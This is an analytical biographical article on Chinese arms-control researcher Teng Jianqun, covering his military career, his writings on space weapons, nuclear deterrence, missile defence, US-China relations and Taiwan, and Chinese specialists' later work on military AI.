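# Teng Jianqun: Military Service, Arms-Control Research and Public Commentary

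## Military service and the move into arms control, 1979 to 2012

Teng Jianqun (滕建群) is a Chinese researcher on arms control, which covers agreed limits on the number, type, deployment or use of weapons. After 25 years in the armed forces, he retired as a colonel in 2004 and joined a foreign ministry think tank in Beijing, where he headed an arms-control centre and later the department for American studies. His subjects have included nuclear weapons, missile defence, weapons in space and relations between China and the United States.

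Teng worked almost entirely within four institutions. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, including the navy. It answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which also directly commands the nuclear missile force, according to Beijing Review's (2009) account of that January's defence white paper. The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's research institute for strategy and doctrine, where serving officers work as researchers. CSIS's *China - U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamic* (2006) lists three participants from the academy at a nuclear conference in Beijing: two senior colonels and a retired lieutenant general. The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) is a civilian think tank under the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

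The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) is harder to classify as official or unofficial. It dates from 2001, judging by its 20th anniversary in September 2021, when a former test-ban negotiator gave a speech that appeared in Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*. Its president, Cheng Jingye, has called it unofficial and "track two", the diplomats' term for talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments, as Guo and Chen reported in *军控协会会长谈阅兵装备* (Global Times, 2025). But the Foreign Ministry supervises the association, as Schearf noted in *Expert Says N. Korean Nuclear Crisis Could Lead to Conflict* (Voice of America, early 2007). A vice foreign minister also spoke at its change of leadership in 2024, which the ministry publicised that year in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Leadership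 Transition Assembly*.

Officials also attend the association's meetings. At one it hosted with an American research centre, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), the guests included senior officials from the US State and Energy Departments and the National Security Council, and many officials from China's foreign and defence ministries. The association is unofficial in that its representatives' statements do not bind the government, but it is less independent than an American advocacy group.

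### Service and degrees

The fullest account of Teng's early career is a biography dated 22 November 2012 from the Asan Institute (2012), a Seoul think tank. According to it, he served in the PLA Navy from 1979 to 1992 and then at the Academy of Military Science, where he was an assistant research fellow and editor-in-chief of its journal, World Military Review. He left the military in September 2004 and has worked at CIIS since.

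He holds four degrees:

| Year | Degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Bachelor's, English literature | PLA Naval Communication College |
| 1995 | Master's, military science | PLA Academy of Military Science |
| 1999 | Master's, South Asian area studies | SOAS, London University |
| 2006 | Doctorate, international relations | Beijing University (usually Peking University in English) |

Teng received his first degree in 1983, so he probably spent much of his first four years in uniform as a student. His subject, English, is unusual for a communications college and suggests that the navy wanted him for language work, though the biography lists no ships, units or postings. He was an assistant research fellow, a fairly junior grade in Chinese institutes, and also edited a journal, which is an odd combination. The biography gives no dates for either post, so he may have held them years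 apart.

Teng was still a serving officer when he took his London degree, a year after Indian and Pakistani nuclear weapons tests had made South Asia an urgent nuclear question. It is not known whether the PLA sent him to London for that reason. In 2016 the South Asia Program of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published his paper *China's Nuclear Deterrence in the Asian and Global Contexts*.

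A second profile, the Carnegie Endowment's *Jianqun Teng*, matches the Asan profile on the essentials of Teng's military career: 25 years of active service, discharge in 2004, and CIIS from then on. The dates are also consistent. But think tanks usually take such profiles from the person concerned, so both probably rest on Teng's own account. Only the Asan profile mentions his rank of colonel, the split between navy and academy, and his editorship. A masthead of World Military Review with his name on it would be better evidence than either profile. Still, nothing in the public record contradicts the account, and it would be strange to invent it, since Chinese colleagues could easily have exposed it.

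Teng's past service does not in itself establish a present tie to the PLA. No known source, including the two profiles, lists a military post for him after September 2004, and from that year onward his institutional affiliation is with the Foreign Ministry. The Asan Institute calls him "Colonel Teng (Ret.)", in line with the convention on the 2006 conference list, which gives serving officers their rank and marks a retired general as retired.

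### Two affiliations at once

Neither profile mentions CACDA, although English-language sources identified Teng with it for several years. In March 2006, *China's Space Ambitions, Issue #2* (Hagt 2006), an announcement of a new journal issue, listed him as director of the association's research department. By early 2007 he was deputy secretary-general, according to Schearf. He still held that post in January 2009, when China Daily's *Anti-nuke efforts face barrier* (2009) quoted him as "deputy general-secretary". The same article names a second deputy, Zhai Dequan. Li Genxin was secretary-general in June 2006, according to the CSIS list, which does not include Teng.

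Teng was therefore at the association by March 2006 and stayed until at least January 2009, with a promotion within the first year or so. No known source gives the dates he joined or left.

This appears to conflict with the statement that he had worked at CIIS since 2004. The most likely explanation is that he held both posts at once. Wang Jia, a contributor to a Carnegie Endowment volume on Chinese nuclear thinking, had a similar career. Wang joined CIIS in 2004, became deputy director of CACDA's secretariat in 2011, and is listed in the volume as deputy director of a CIIS office. The Foreign Ministry oversees both bodies, so lending staff from one to the other would be simple. But this explanation is inferred from Wang's career, and no document confirms the arrangement for Teng.

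No statement by Teng on why he chose arms control has come to light. The move was a fairly natural one, since people from the Chinese military also took part in arms-control discussions. In July 2004, two months before he retired, CACDA and the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California held a conference on non-proliferation. China Daily (2004) quoted one of the speakers, Pan Zhenqiang, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University. The Chinese participants in the 2006 conference included serving officers, diplomats and scientists from the nuclear weapons establishment. Teng had edited a military journal, read English and held a London degree, so he was well suited to join them.

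### Weapons in space

The Asan Institute credits Teng with several dozen articles and "numerous reports and books" by 2012 but names none, and his main books from these years remain unidentified. His best-documented piece is a March 2006 essay in *China Security*, an English-language journal that the World Security Institute in Washington produced to introduce Chinese specialists to American readers. *Riding a Tiger* (2007), a student-style essay on a blog, gives its full title as *Trends in China's Space Program and the Prevention of Outer Space Weaponization*. The journal's editors, Blair and Chen (2006), summarize the essay in detail and criticize it in *The Space Security Dilemma*.

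Armed forces everywhere depend more and more on satellites. Teng accepted the common military view that whoever controls outer space will also control the Earth, which gives every major power a reason to compete for it. He expected this competition, together with rapid progress in space and information technology, to end with weapons in orbit. He therefore argued that China should stop denying the trend and work for rules that slow and confine it. He considered timing most important, because governments can still restrict a technology at an early stage, especially a dual-use one (with both civilian and military applications), but this is far harder once it is mature and deployed. He wanted something like a non-proliferation regime for space weapons, set up early.

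His precedent was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Riding a Tiger* quotes him as writing that it took effect 30 years after the first use of nuclear weapons and lost much of its force as a result. The gap was actually 25 years, from 1945 to 1970, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

Blair and Chen, Teng's editors, read the essay as a declaration that weapons in space are inevitable, and thought it "somewhat" defied official policy, since Beijing was campaigning for a ban. But in the sentence they quoted, Teng wrote that war will spread into space "if no constraints are placed on it", and in the passage Hagt chose for the announcement, he called on other countries to halt or at least slow the drift. He seems closer to the official position than his editors supposed. They also objected that his picture of future war, with "digital troops" fighting in an "electromagnetic space",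 was too vague to regulate, and this is harder to answer because a treaty has to define what it limits. They hoped he would supply the details in later work.

They also attributed his pessimism to his military background, but Chinese officers evidently did not all share it. In the same issue of the journal, Sun Dangen, a research fellow at Teng's old employer, the Academy of Military Science, wrote one of the most hopeful essays, calling for broad cooperation with the United States in space. A task force of senior officers under Major General Chang Xianqi, however, had reached the same bleak conclusion as Teng in a Chinese book, *Military Astronautics*.

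On 11 January 2007, within ten months of the essay's publication, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. The government kept silent until 23 January, when it confirmed the foreign reports, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chinese Proud, Defensive About ASAT Test* (2007). The test supported Teng's pessimism more than the caution of Eric Hagt, who in the same issue had disputed a Pentagon claim that China planned to field anti-satellite weapons because nobody had evidence of a test. But it also created a problem for Teng's proposal, since China itself had now carried the technology past the early stage at which he thought restraint would be easiest. *Riding a Tiger* offers a more favorable interpretation, that Beijing ran the test to frighten Washington into negotiating a treaty, but gives no direct evidence of that motive.

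### Korea, missile defence and nuclear secrecy

In early 2007, while at CACDA, Teng told foreign journalists in Beijing that a war between the United States and North Korea might draw China in on North Korea's side. He said China had a border and regional interests to protect and a 1961 mutual defence treaty with North Korea, though China's leaders would decide what the treaty required. He thought such a war would be disastrous for China. He was also pessimistic about the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and wanted Washington to move first by lifting financial sanctions. Schearf reported him saying that he was not speaking for the government; the state-backed All-China Journalists' Association had arranged the meeting. The money frozen under the sanctions was returned to North Korea that June, and the North shut its Yongbyon reactor in July, which suggests that Teng had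 identified a real obstacle, although the talks collapsed in 2009.

Commenting on the new defence white paper in January 2009, Teng told China Daily that American missile defence offered no benefit to nuclear disarmament and that "the imbalance in world security" would push some actors to seek nuclear weapons for protection. Missile defence, which uses interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, is a particular concern for countries with small arsenals. China relies on a few missiles surviving a first strike and getting through in reply. Interceptors that could never stop a full Russian attack might stop those few, and China would then have to build more missiles or accept a weaker deterrent. A Defence Ministry spokesman criticised the American system in the same article, so Teng's position here was close to the official line.

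From January to June 2010, Teng was a visiting fellow at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), in a project on Asia and the Pacific run by John Lewis, a historian of China's nuclear weapons. CISAC's *Teng Jianqun* lists his subject as the initiative for a nuclear-free world and its implications for relations between China and the United States. The initiative grew out of a 2007 newspaper article in which four American elder statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called for a world without nuclear weapons. By the time of the fellowship, Teng was director of the CIIS Centre for Arms Control and International Security Studies, a post he still held in November 2012. The CISAC page is the earliest known evidence that he held it.

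One article that came out of the visit appeared in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao on 29 May 2010. Earlier that month the United States had revealed the size of its nuclear stockpile, 5,113 warheads, and commentators expected pressure on China to do the same. In *Transparency Conceals Fear*, Teng (2010) argued that the American demand for openness came from anxiety about China's modernisation. He counted more than 30 mentions of China in that spring's US *Nuclear Posture Review* and 17 of transparency, most of them in connection with China. He also asked why Washington did not press Britain and France if secrecy were its real concern.

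That comparison was weak because France had announced in 2008 that it had fewer than 300 warheads, and Britain had declared a ceiling of 225 three days before the article came out.

Teng then argued that the anxiety was groundless. China's arsenal was a fraction of the American or Russian one, he said, and would remain so even if both countries halved theirs. In peacetime China aimed its weapons at nobody and raised their alert level only under nuclear threat, whereas American and Russian missiles could be launched within minutes. He added that a small nuclear power keeps its numbers vague so that its deterrent stays reliable. An obvious objection to this last argument is that a total alone, unlike a map of launch sites, gives an attacker little help. Teng did not discuss this, though he could have replied that even the total matters when a force is very small, because an attacker who knows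 it also knows when no missiles are left to strike back.

Teng also predicted in the article that, in the circumstances of the time, China would not go against the trend and greatly enlarge its arsenal, because economic development came first and would for the foreseeable future. (The published English translation omits "greatly", which makes the claim stronger than it is in Chinese.) Even the milder prediction was wrong. Outside estimates put the Chinese stockpile at around 240 warheads in 2010, and the US Defense Department's figure passed 600 in 2024. Teng had assumed that a government devoted to growth would not pay for a large nuclear build-up, but China became rich enough to afford both.

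His forecast about diplomacy was more accurate. He predicted that nuclear talks with Washington would progress slowly because the two countries' forces were so unequal, and in the Chinese text he compared such talks to an adult and a child discussing strategic cooperation. Official exchanges on nuclear weapons remained rare over the following years, and Beijing suspended them in July 2024, though it cited American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason.

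## Writing on nuclear weapons, Taiwan and the United States, 2012 to 2022

Teng became director of the CIIS Department for American Studies between November 2012 and June 2014. The Asan Institute's November 2012 biography of him mentions only his arms-control post. *IAS Interview with Dr. Teng Jianqun*, which the Bratislava think tank CEIAS posted on 21 June 2014, introduces him as director of both the department and the arms-control centre, so he held both posts for a time.

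No known source says when he stopped directing the department. His byline still gave his title as director in February 2017. China-US Focus' *Shen Yamei*, an undated author page whose newest article is from May 2022, lists his colleague Shen as director. Bush China Foundation's *Yamei Shen*, also undated, calls Shen "director and associate research fellow with" the department, which could just mean the head of a section. A June 2022 interview describes Teng only as a researcher, but journalists often shorten titles.

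The new post brought him closer to diplomacy. In July 2015 he spoke in Washington alongside the CIIS president, Su Ge, at an event recorded in Brookings' *U.S.-China Relations* (2015). Brookings' *Regional Cooperation and Competition* (2016) is a transcript of their return visit the following February. Su told the audience that the Foreign Ministry had added a young man to the delegation, turning it from "Track 2 into Track 1.5", and that the group would write up its findings for China's leaders. The host, Cheng Li, credited Teng with an important role in linking the military with the Foreign Ministry. Hosts often praise guests when introducing them, so this is weak evidence that Teng had a formal liaison job, but it suggests that his military past still mattered to Americans more than a decade after he retired.

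Teng spoke for only a few minutes. He said that cooperation and competition between the two countries had both intensified, and he called the standoff in the South China Sea a contest between two maritime powers. He was nonetheless "quite optimistic", partly because the two militaries had recently signed agreements that he thought helped keep the peace. Kenneth Lieberthal, a Brookings China specialist, agreed about the military dialogue but said he could not think of a single Asian regional issue on which relations were improving.

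### The 2016 paper on nuclear deterrence

Teng's fullest statement on nuclear weapons is the paper he published with the Carnegie Endowment on 30 June 2016, which starts from a pessimistic view of disarmament. The United States and Russia were cutting their arsenals under the New START treaty but modernising what remained, so he judged that the weapons had become more capable overall. He counted four resolutions on arms control among the 64 that the UN Security Council adopted in 2015, most of them about North Korea. He saw the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States abandoned in 2018, as the main exception and a model for solving such disputes by negotiation.

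He then gave two reasons why China built the bomb. The first was nuclear blackmail. In the 1950s the Korean War, the war in Indochina and the American treaty with Taiwan made China's new government fear an American nuclear attack, and after the break with Moscow it feared a Soviet one as well. The second was the superpowers' monopoly. China's early leaders believed that nuclear war was more likely if only their opponents had the weapons, and that abolition would become possible only once the monopoly ended. They therefore saw the bomb more as political leverage than as a weapon to fight with.

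These two motives require forces of different sizes, although Teng did not make this distinction. A successful test is enough to break a monopoly. Resisting blackmail requires weapons that would survive an attack, and the number needed depends on the attacker's capabilities.

As evidence of restraint, he wrote that China carried out 33 nuclear tests between October 1964 and June 1987, the fewest of the five official nuclear powers. The figure is right for those dates, but China went on testing until July 1996 and reached 45, which ties it with Britain for the fewest. The omission matters little to his argument, because 45 is still far fewer than the more than a thousand American tests.

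From this history he derived minimum deterrence, which means keeping only enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back. This "second strike" had to be large enough that no government would risk provoking it, but China did not need to match any other country's arsenal. He therefore put quality ahead of quantity and described how mobile solid-fuel missiles were replacing older liquid-fuel missiles in silos. Mobile missiles are harder to find, and solid-fuel missiles do not have to be fuelled before launch.

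### Four reasons for no first use

China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and most of the paper's policy argument defends that pledge against Chinese critics. According to Teng, some scholars and officers wanted to attach conditions to it because China's wealth now lay along its east coast and new conventional weapons could do damage that once required a nuclear bomb. Researchers at the PLA's National Defence University and at his own former employer, the Academy of Military Science, had suggested that if these conventional weapons hit the capital or the Three Gorges Dam, China could answer with nuclear weapons and still call it self-defence.

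Teng dismissed this as a debate within academic circles, which is odd because in the same passage he called these two institutes the most important military think tanks in China. The debate also spread beyond those circles. In 2021 Sha Zukang, the former test-ban negotiator, proposed in a speech at CACDA's anniversary reconsidering whether the pledge should apply unconditionally to the United States.

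One of Teng's four reasons for keeping the pledge unchanged was that it is state policy and reflects a Chinese philosophy of war. This may explain why leaders are attached to it, but governments change policies, and the officers who wanted to amend this one came from the same culture.

He also wrote that China faced no large-scale conventional war in the predictable future. That forecast depends above all on Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to expect a war with the United States there, this reason would no longer hold.

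He next argued that the PLA could protect the mainland from invasion. A country that expects to lose a conventional war has a motive to threaten nuclear first use, as NATO did when it faced larger Soviet-led armies. China's conventional forces have grown much stronger since 2016, so the argument is better now than when he made it. But the critics were worried about a missile strike on a dam, not an invasion, so the argument doesn't address their concern.

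His last reason was cost. He thought giving up the pledge would completely change the structure and deployment of the nuclear force, and that the government "would not pay the bill" for the enlargement this required. He did not explain why the force would have to grow, but the usual reasoning, which is sound, is that retaliation requires only enough warheads to destroy some cities, while striking first makes sense only if it destroys most of the enemy's weapons. That takes many more warheads, more accurate ones, and a higher state of alert. Whether Beijing would pay for this depends on its budgets and priorities, and events have weakened this reason more than the other three.

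### THAAD and the size of the arsenal

Teng had criticised American missile defence since at least 2009. By 2016 the dispute was about Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a system that shoots down missiles in the last part of their flight. Washington wanted to place a THAAD battery in South Korea to protect against the North. Teng saw it as an addition to a chain of American installations off China's east coast, comparable to the one facing Russia in Eastern Europe.

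He objected to THAAD for three reasons. It would weaken China's deterrent and so upset the balance between China, the United States and Russia. It would draw South Korea into closer military cooperation with Japan, which Seoul had long avoided. And it would spoil relations between China and South Korea.

The two political predictions proved largely accurate. Washington and Seoul announced the THAAD deployment eight days after the paper came out, and China retaliated by cutting off group tourism and putting pressure on Lotte, the South Korean company that had provided the land. In December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea began sharing missile-warning data in real time, though North Korea's missile programme was a major reason for that and THAAD was at most a contributing cause.

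The military objection is less well argued. Teng wrote that THAAD "mainly targets" ballistic missiles with a range of more than 3,500 kilometres, which is close to the reverse of the truth. The system is designed to intercept short-range and medium-range missiles and some intermediate-range ones. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed on 3,500 kilometres as the maximum range of test targets for defences of this class. The error matters because it makes THAAD look useless to South Korea, which the North can hit from a few hundred kilometres away, and well suited to stopping China's long-range missiles. In fact, a battery in South Korea could not intercept a Chinese missile on its way to the United States. Other Chinese specialists argued more convincingly that the system's powerful radar could track Chinese missiles early in flight and help American defences elsewhere tell real warheads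 from decoys.

Teng also made two statements about China's response that are hard to reconcile. Discussing THAAD, he warned that China would take countermeasures, including "increasing the size of its arsenal". A little later he predicted that modernisation would address the quality of China's warheads and not their number. He may have used "arsenal" to mean missiles, including conventional ones. But the conflict is not only a matter of wording, because minimum deterrence does not set a fixed number of weapons.

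Suppose that China wants 20 warheads to reach their targets after an attack. If the attack destroys 80 per cent of its force and interceptors stop half of the rest, China needs 200 warheads. If the attacker improves and destroys 90 per cent, China needs 400, so a government can double its arsenal and still sincerely call it the minimum.

China more than doubled its stockpile, which outside estimates put at about 260 warheads in 2016 and 600 at the start of 2025, the year for which Teng made his forecasts. In December 2025 the US Defense Department reported that growth had slowed, but it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China also returned to using silos, building about 350 new ones for long-range missiles, most of them for solid-fuel missiles. Teng had expected a "lean" force that kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. The Stockholm International Peace Research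 Institute has judged since 2024 that China may now keep a small number of warheads mounted on missiles.

So his belief that Beijing would not pay for a much larger force was wrong, as it had been in 2010. The build-up is consistent with his warning about THAAD but does little to prove it. A single battery has about 48 interceptors, far too few to explain hundreds of extra warheads, and construction of the silo fields became visible only in 2021. American missile defence as a whole, American precision weapons and an expectation of long rivalry are all more plausible causes, but Beijing has never published an explanation that would let anyone rank them.

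Teng correctly predicted that China would keep its no-first-use pledge through 2025, and the government restated the pledge without conditions in its arms-control white paper of November 2025. But part of his reasoning was that China would not pay for a bigger force, and it paid for one and kept the pledge anyway. Either his other reasons were enough or the leadership had motives he did not list. A sceptic would add that a promise is easy to repeat, and that a large force on higher alert would make it easier to break. The Chinese side replies that a country whose force can survive an attack has less reason to fire early, and outsiders cannot tell which view is right by counting warheads.

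Two of the paper's smaller forecasts also failed. Teng thought a stronger China might join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms-control talks and perhaps take a leading role, but Beijing refused when the Trump administration proposed three-way talks in 2019 and 2020. He also expected China's nuclear strategy to become "much clearer to the world". Beijing showed new nuclear missiles at a parade in September 2025 but still does not say how many warheads it has.

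### Two forecasts about Donald Trump

After the American election of November 2016, Teng wrote two short articles about the incoming president for China-US Focus, an English-language website that publishes commentary by Chinese and American writers. In *Neutrality*, Teng (2016) argued that Trump might return the United States to its old habit of staying out of other countries' quarrels. Neutrality had kept the country out of Europe's wars and let it trade with everyone when it was young and weak, and again at the start of the First World War. Teng thought long wars and the financial crisis had weakened the United States again, so he expected it to retreat from regional disputes in Asia, the Middle East and Europe.

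The historical example is weaker than he acknowledged. By his own figures, American exports to Britain and France rose from $754 million in 1914 to $2.75 billion in 1916, while exports to Germany fell from $245 million to $29 million. The United States was neutral in those years, but its trade heavily favored Britain and France, and it entered the war on their side in 1917.

His economic forecast was the strongest part of the article. He expected Trump to use tariffs, lawsuits and currency policy against China and other countries, and to set off "more trade wars". American tariffs on Chinese goods began in July 2018, and by then the United States had also put duties on steel from its allies. Trump did also withdraw from several international agreements. Military retreat was much less consistent, and in Taiwan's case the opposite happened. About two weeks after the article appeared, Trump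 took a phone call from Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. According to Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, there were 11 arms sales to the island in his first term, worth nearly $20 billion.

Teng also thought that Trump would probably soften American policy towards the major powers, and said relations with Russia would certainly improve. Trump was friendly to Vladimir Putin in person. But in December 2017 the Trump administration named both China and Russia as rivals trying to change the world order, and in 2018 it expelled 60 Russian officials.

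By 8 February 2017 Teng had changed his mind about China. In *China-US Relations Brace for a Period of Adaptation* (Teng, 2017), he wrote that the new administration would treat China as its primary rival. He attributed this to an American inclination to focus on China that dated from the end of the Cold War, not to Trump. In his view, the attacks of September 2001, the Arab uprisings and the crisis in Ukraine had only delayed the shift. This analysis is better than the one he had offered less than three months earlier, and the continuation of the tariffs and the rivalry under Joe Biden supports it.

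He was still too hopeful about the consequences. He expected friction over trade but also compromise, because Trump was "less ideological" and liked deals. He thought the two governments might create new channels for talks and that negotiations on an investment treaty could speed up. He concluded that China would adapt and keep relations "on an even keel".

For a few months Teng seemed to be right. The day after the article appeared, Trump promised Xi Jinping that he would honour the "One China" policy, under which Washington has official relations with Beijing and only unofficial ones with Taiwan. According to SIIS, a Shanghai think tank, this opened the way to a comfortable first summit in Florida in April, earlier than most people had expected. The two sides set up four new dialogues there, but these soon lapsed, and the investment treaty made no progress. Three Peking University scholars,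 Hu Ran, Zhao Jianwei and Wang Jisi, reviewed the decade in *China International Strategy Review* and found that by the end of 2018 relations had reached a low point rarely seen in 40 years. They thought the best possible outcome was struggle without a complete break. The trade deal of January 2020 shows that Teng was right about Trump's taste for bargaining, but he seems to have overestimated how far a trade bargain could steady the rest of the relationship.

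### The 2022 interview on Taiwan

By June 2022 little of this optimism remained. That month American and Taiwanese officials held the Monterey Talks, an annual security meeting, which ended in Washington on 23 June, according to *Chinese Media Outlet 'People's Daily' On U.S.-Taiwan 'Monterey' Security Talks* (2022), published by the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI) in Washington. The next day a Chinese outlet, Capital News, published an interview with Teng about the talks. MEMRI translated excerpts into English and gave an address on the Beijing Daily website for the original. No copy of the Chinese text has been found, so the wording below is the translator's. MEMRI also chose the excerpts, and its critics have long accused it of favouring hostile material.

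Teng mainly argued that American arms sales to Taiwan had undergone "a qualitative change", from defensive weapons to ones that were both defensive and offensive. He said Washington used to sell the island a lot of junk for protection money but was now supplying modern F-16V fighters and Harpoon missiles that could reach the mainland. In his view, the United States could not station troops on Taiwan, so it was using arms sales to build a missile system along the "first island chain", the line of islands off China's coast that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. He also pointed to shared data links and to a radar on Taiwan with a range of more than 2,500 kilometres.

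This claim has some basis. In October 2020 the United States approved two types of missile for Taiwan with ranges of well over 200 kilometres, enough to cross the strait and hit targets on land. These are better examples than the Harpoon, which can barely reach the other side. But by 2022 American policy was moving the other way. Three days before the interview, Hammond-Chambers (2022), the head of a business group that promotes arms sales, complained in *Monterey Talks* that the Biden administration was telling Taiwan to buy weapons for a single contingency, a landing like D-Day. He wanted a wider range of weapons and thought the restriction left dangerous gaps. His complaint suggests that Washington was not trying to turn Taiwan into an offensive base.

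Teng's explanation for Taiwan's purchase of 108 American Abrams tanks was more speculative. He said they were too heavy for the island's rice fields and bridges, a criticism that many American analysts shared. He concluded that they were really American equipment, stored in advance for US forces to use in a regional conflict. He offered no evidence for this, at least in the excerpts. The simpler explanation is that Taiwan's generals wanted the tanks, which its army began receiving in December 2024 and put into its own units.

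Teng said Biden's remark in Japan in May 2022, that the United States would defend Taiwan militarily, was a signal to Tokyo and Taipei and not a slip of the tongue. In his view, Washington was keeping its old policy of ambiguity in name while changing its content. This is a reasonable reading, since Biden had already said much the same thing more than once. Teng went further, saying that American media and think tanks were talking up an invasion of Taiwan to provoke one and trap China in it, as he believed the West had done to Russia in Ukraine.

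The Carnegie paper was for foreign specialists on nuclear weapons. It has footnotes, cites Indian and American scholars and sets out to explain Chinese policy. In the interview, Teng told Chinese readers what "we" would do and spoke of American "collusion" with Taiwan and of a military-industrial complex grabbing taxpayers' wallets. He was fairly restrained by the standards of the Chinese press that week. Analysts in Global Times' *US building 'asymmetric capability' for Taiwan island pure 'daydreaming'* (2022) mocked the idea that Taiwan could hold off the PLA, whereas Teng took the weapons seriously and discussed them one by one.

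His reasoning had changed little. In 2016 he had treated a missile battery in South Korea as a means of tying three countries' forces together, and in 2022 he described radars and data links on Taiwan in much the same way. But his view of the danger had changed. He had supported keeping no first use partly on the grounds that nobody would fight a large conventional war against China in the foreseeable future. Six years later he said that China alone would decide when reunification happened, and he quoted with approval the defence minister's warning that China would "fight at all costs" to stop Taiwan from seceding.

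## From arms control to artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

No public statement by Teng on artificial intelligence (AI) has come to light in Chinese or English, whether on its use in weapons or in the command of nuclear forces, the race between the United States and China to develop it, or the fear that people could lose control of it. Chinese newspapers and broadcasters often quote think-tank researchers, and many of these items are hard to trace by name, so he may well have made a passing remark about drones. A long written argument about AI, like his 2006 essay on space or his 2016 paper on deterrence, would be easier to find, so one is less likely to exist.

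Other Chinese arms-control specialists began working seriously on AI in about 2019. Their work shows how AI became a subject in Teng's field, but it is not evidence of his views.

### Why arms-control specialists took up AI

Part of the reason is diplomatic routine. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty restricts mines, incendiary weapons and a few other arms. China's disarmament diplomats handle the treaty, so the new technology went to people who already dealt with nuclear weapons and space.

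AI also affects nuclear deterrence directly. Software that could find mobile launchers in satellite images and radar data would make a small nuclear force easier to destroy. A government that feared this might build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner.

The Chinese scholars Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argued in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025) that the United States was letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons, which made a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely in a crisis. They also expected an arms race in which each side's forces became harder to observe and the technology harder to control. Yet they advised Beijing to build up its own AI-enabled forces while promoting global rules for them. If American military AI can set off an arms race, as they argued, it is hard to see why Chinese military AI would not feed one. They could reply that a country without the technology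 has little influence over the rules. According to Teng's 2016 paper, China's early leaders reasoned in much the same way about nuclear weapons.

International meetings also drew in the specialists. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019) collected East Asian views for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in October 2019. That month, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution began unofficial talks on AI and security. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, and each side had published three reports on AI terminology, according to the Tsinghua center's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). In May 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to resume government talks on AI. Teng had previously spoken at Brookings but has no known connection to the Tsinghua-Brookings talks.

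### CACDA's 2019 paper

In July 2019, Teng's former association, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), published *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications*. The paper was written for a workshop that the UN disarmament office organised with two American research centres, Stanley and Stimson. There are no grounds for crediting it to Teng, because CACDA is the only named author, his name does not appear in the paper, and the last firm date for his post at the association is more than ten years earlier.

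CACDA defined AI as research into "simulating, extending, and expanding human intelligence" and the systems this research produces. It distinguished narrow AI, which does a specific task such as translation, from strong AI, which could plan, reason and learn much as a person does, and from superintelligence, which would far surpass the human brain. It cited Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who thought that discussion of AI in international relations should be limited to existing technology.

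That was sensible advice in 2019, when officials could easily have spent a workshop discussing speculative technology. But it left CACDA with little to offer on general-purpose systems, which arrived within a few years. A language model that can translate, write code and sort intelligence reports does too much to be narrow AI. It is not clearly strong AI either, because CACDA included "an autonomous consciousness" in its definition of strong AI.

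The definition is also far too broad for arms control, since no treaty could limit everything that extends human intelligence. CACDA seems to have recognised the problem, since the first item on its list of legal questions was how to define autonomous weapons and how mines, drones and missiles differ in autonomy. Teng's 2006 essay on space had drawn a similar objection from its editors.

On military uses, CACDA separated AI that improves existing weapons from AI that helps commanders decide or makes decisions itself. It expected AI-enabled weapons to be cheaper, survive better on the battlefield and fight in all weather, and it thought speed was one of their biggest advantages. As an example, it cited a simulated air battle in 2016 in which a program called Alpha defeated a human pilot. CACDA wrote that Alpha won because it could react 250 times faster than the human brain. The developers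 made a weaker claim, that Alpha could work out a plan 250 times faster than its opponent could blink.

CACDA also wrote that commanders could run a war plan through AI-assisted war games to find its weak points, first with people playing against the machine and later with machines playing each other. AI could also predict the outcome of a war more accurately, trace the source of a cyberattack, or help mechanics find parts that were about to fail. CACDA described armed ground robots as well, including one that the US Marine Corps tested in July 2016 and a 12-kilogram Israeli model called DOGO.

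CACDA named only foreign weapons in the paper, including American, Israeli, Russian and French defensive systems that can already fire by themselves, normally as a last option. The omission of Chinese weapons is unsurprising because the Foreign Ministry supervises CACDA, but it made the paper less useful to foreign participants, who could already read about American and Israeli robots in the defence press. They would have learned more from an account of what the PLA was building.

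The hardest problem in the paper is how to combine speed with human control. CACDA predicted that fighting between autonomous systems would become commonplace, and wrote that people already had to rely on such systems in cyberspace and electronic warfare. It expected hypersonic missiles and massed drones to bring "flash wars", in which autonomous fighting "might be the only way out". Yet it also described human soldiers as the ultimate decision makers, and said the biggest challenge in getting people and machines to work together was ensuring that a person could take over at any time.

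Suppose that a swarm of drones will arrive in 20 seconds and the defending system needs two seconds to assign a weapon to each of them. An officer can stop the system in the remaining time but cannot check every target. If the system must wait until the officer has checked them all, some drones get through. CACDA did not say whether it would accept unchecked targets or let some drones through. It raised the related question of whether a commander should have to switch a machine on because it responds faster than a person, but did not answer it.

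### Law, ethics and the nuclear comparison

CACDA was pessimistic about AI treaties. It cited Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who thought that arms control for AI was in its infancy because the military advantages would be large and governments would struggle to define the technology or monitor compliance. It also repeated a common comparison between AI and electricity, which no country could be forbidden to use. The United States and the Soviet Union had limited their weapons, but CACDA thought a similar agreement on algorithms was unlikely while relations between the major powers were so poor.

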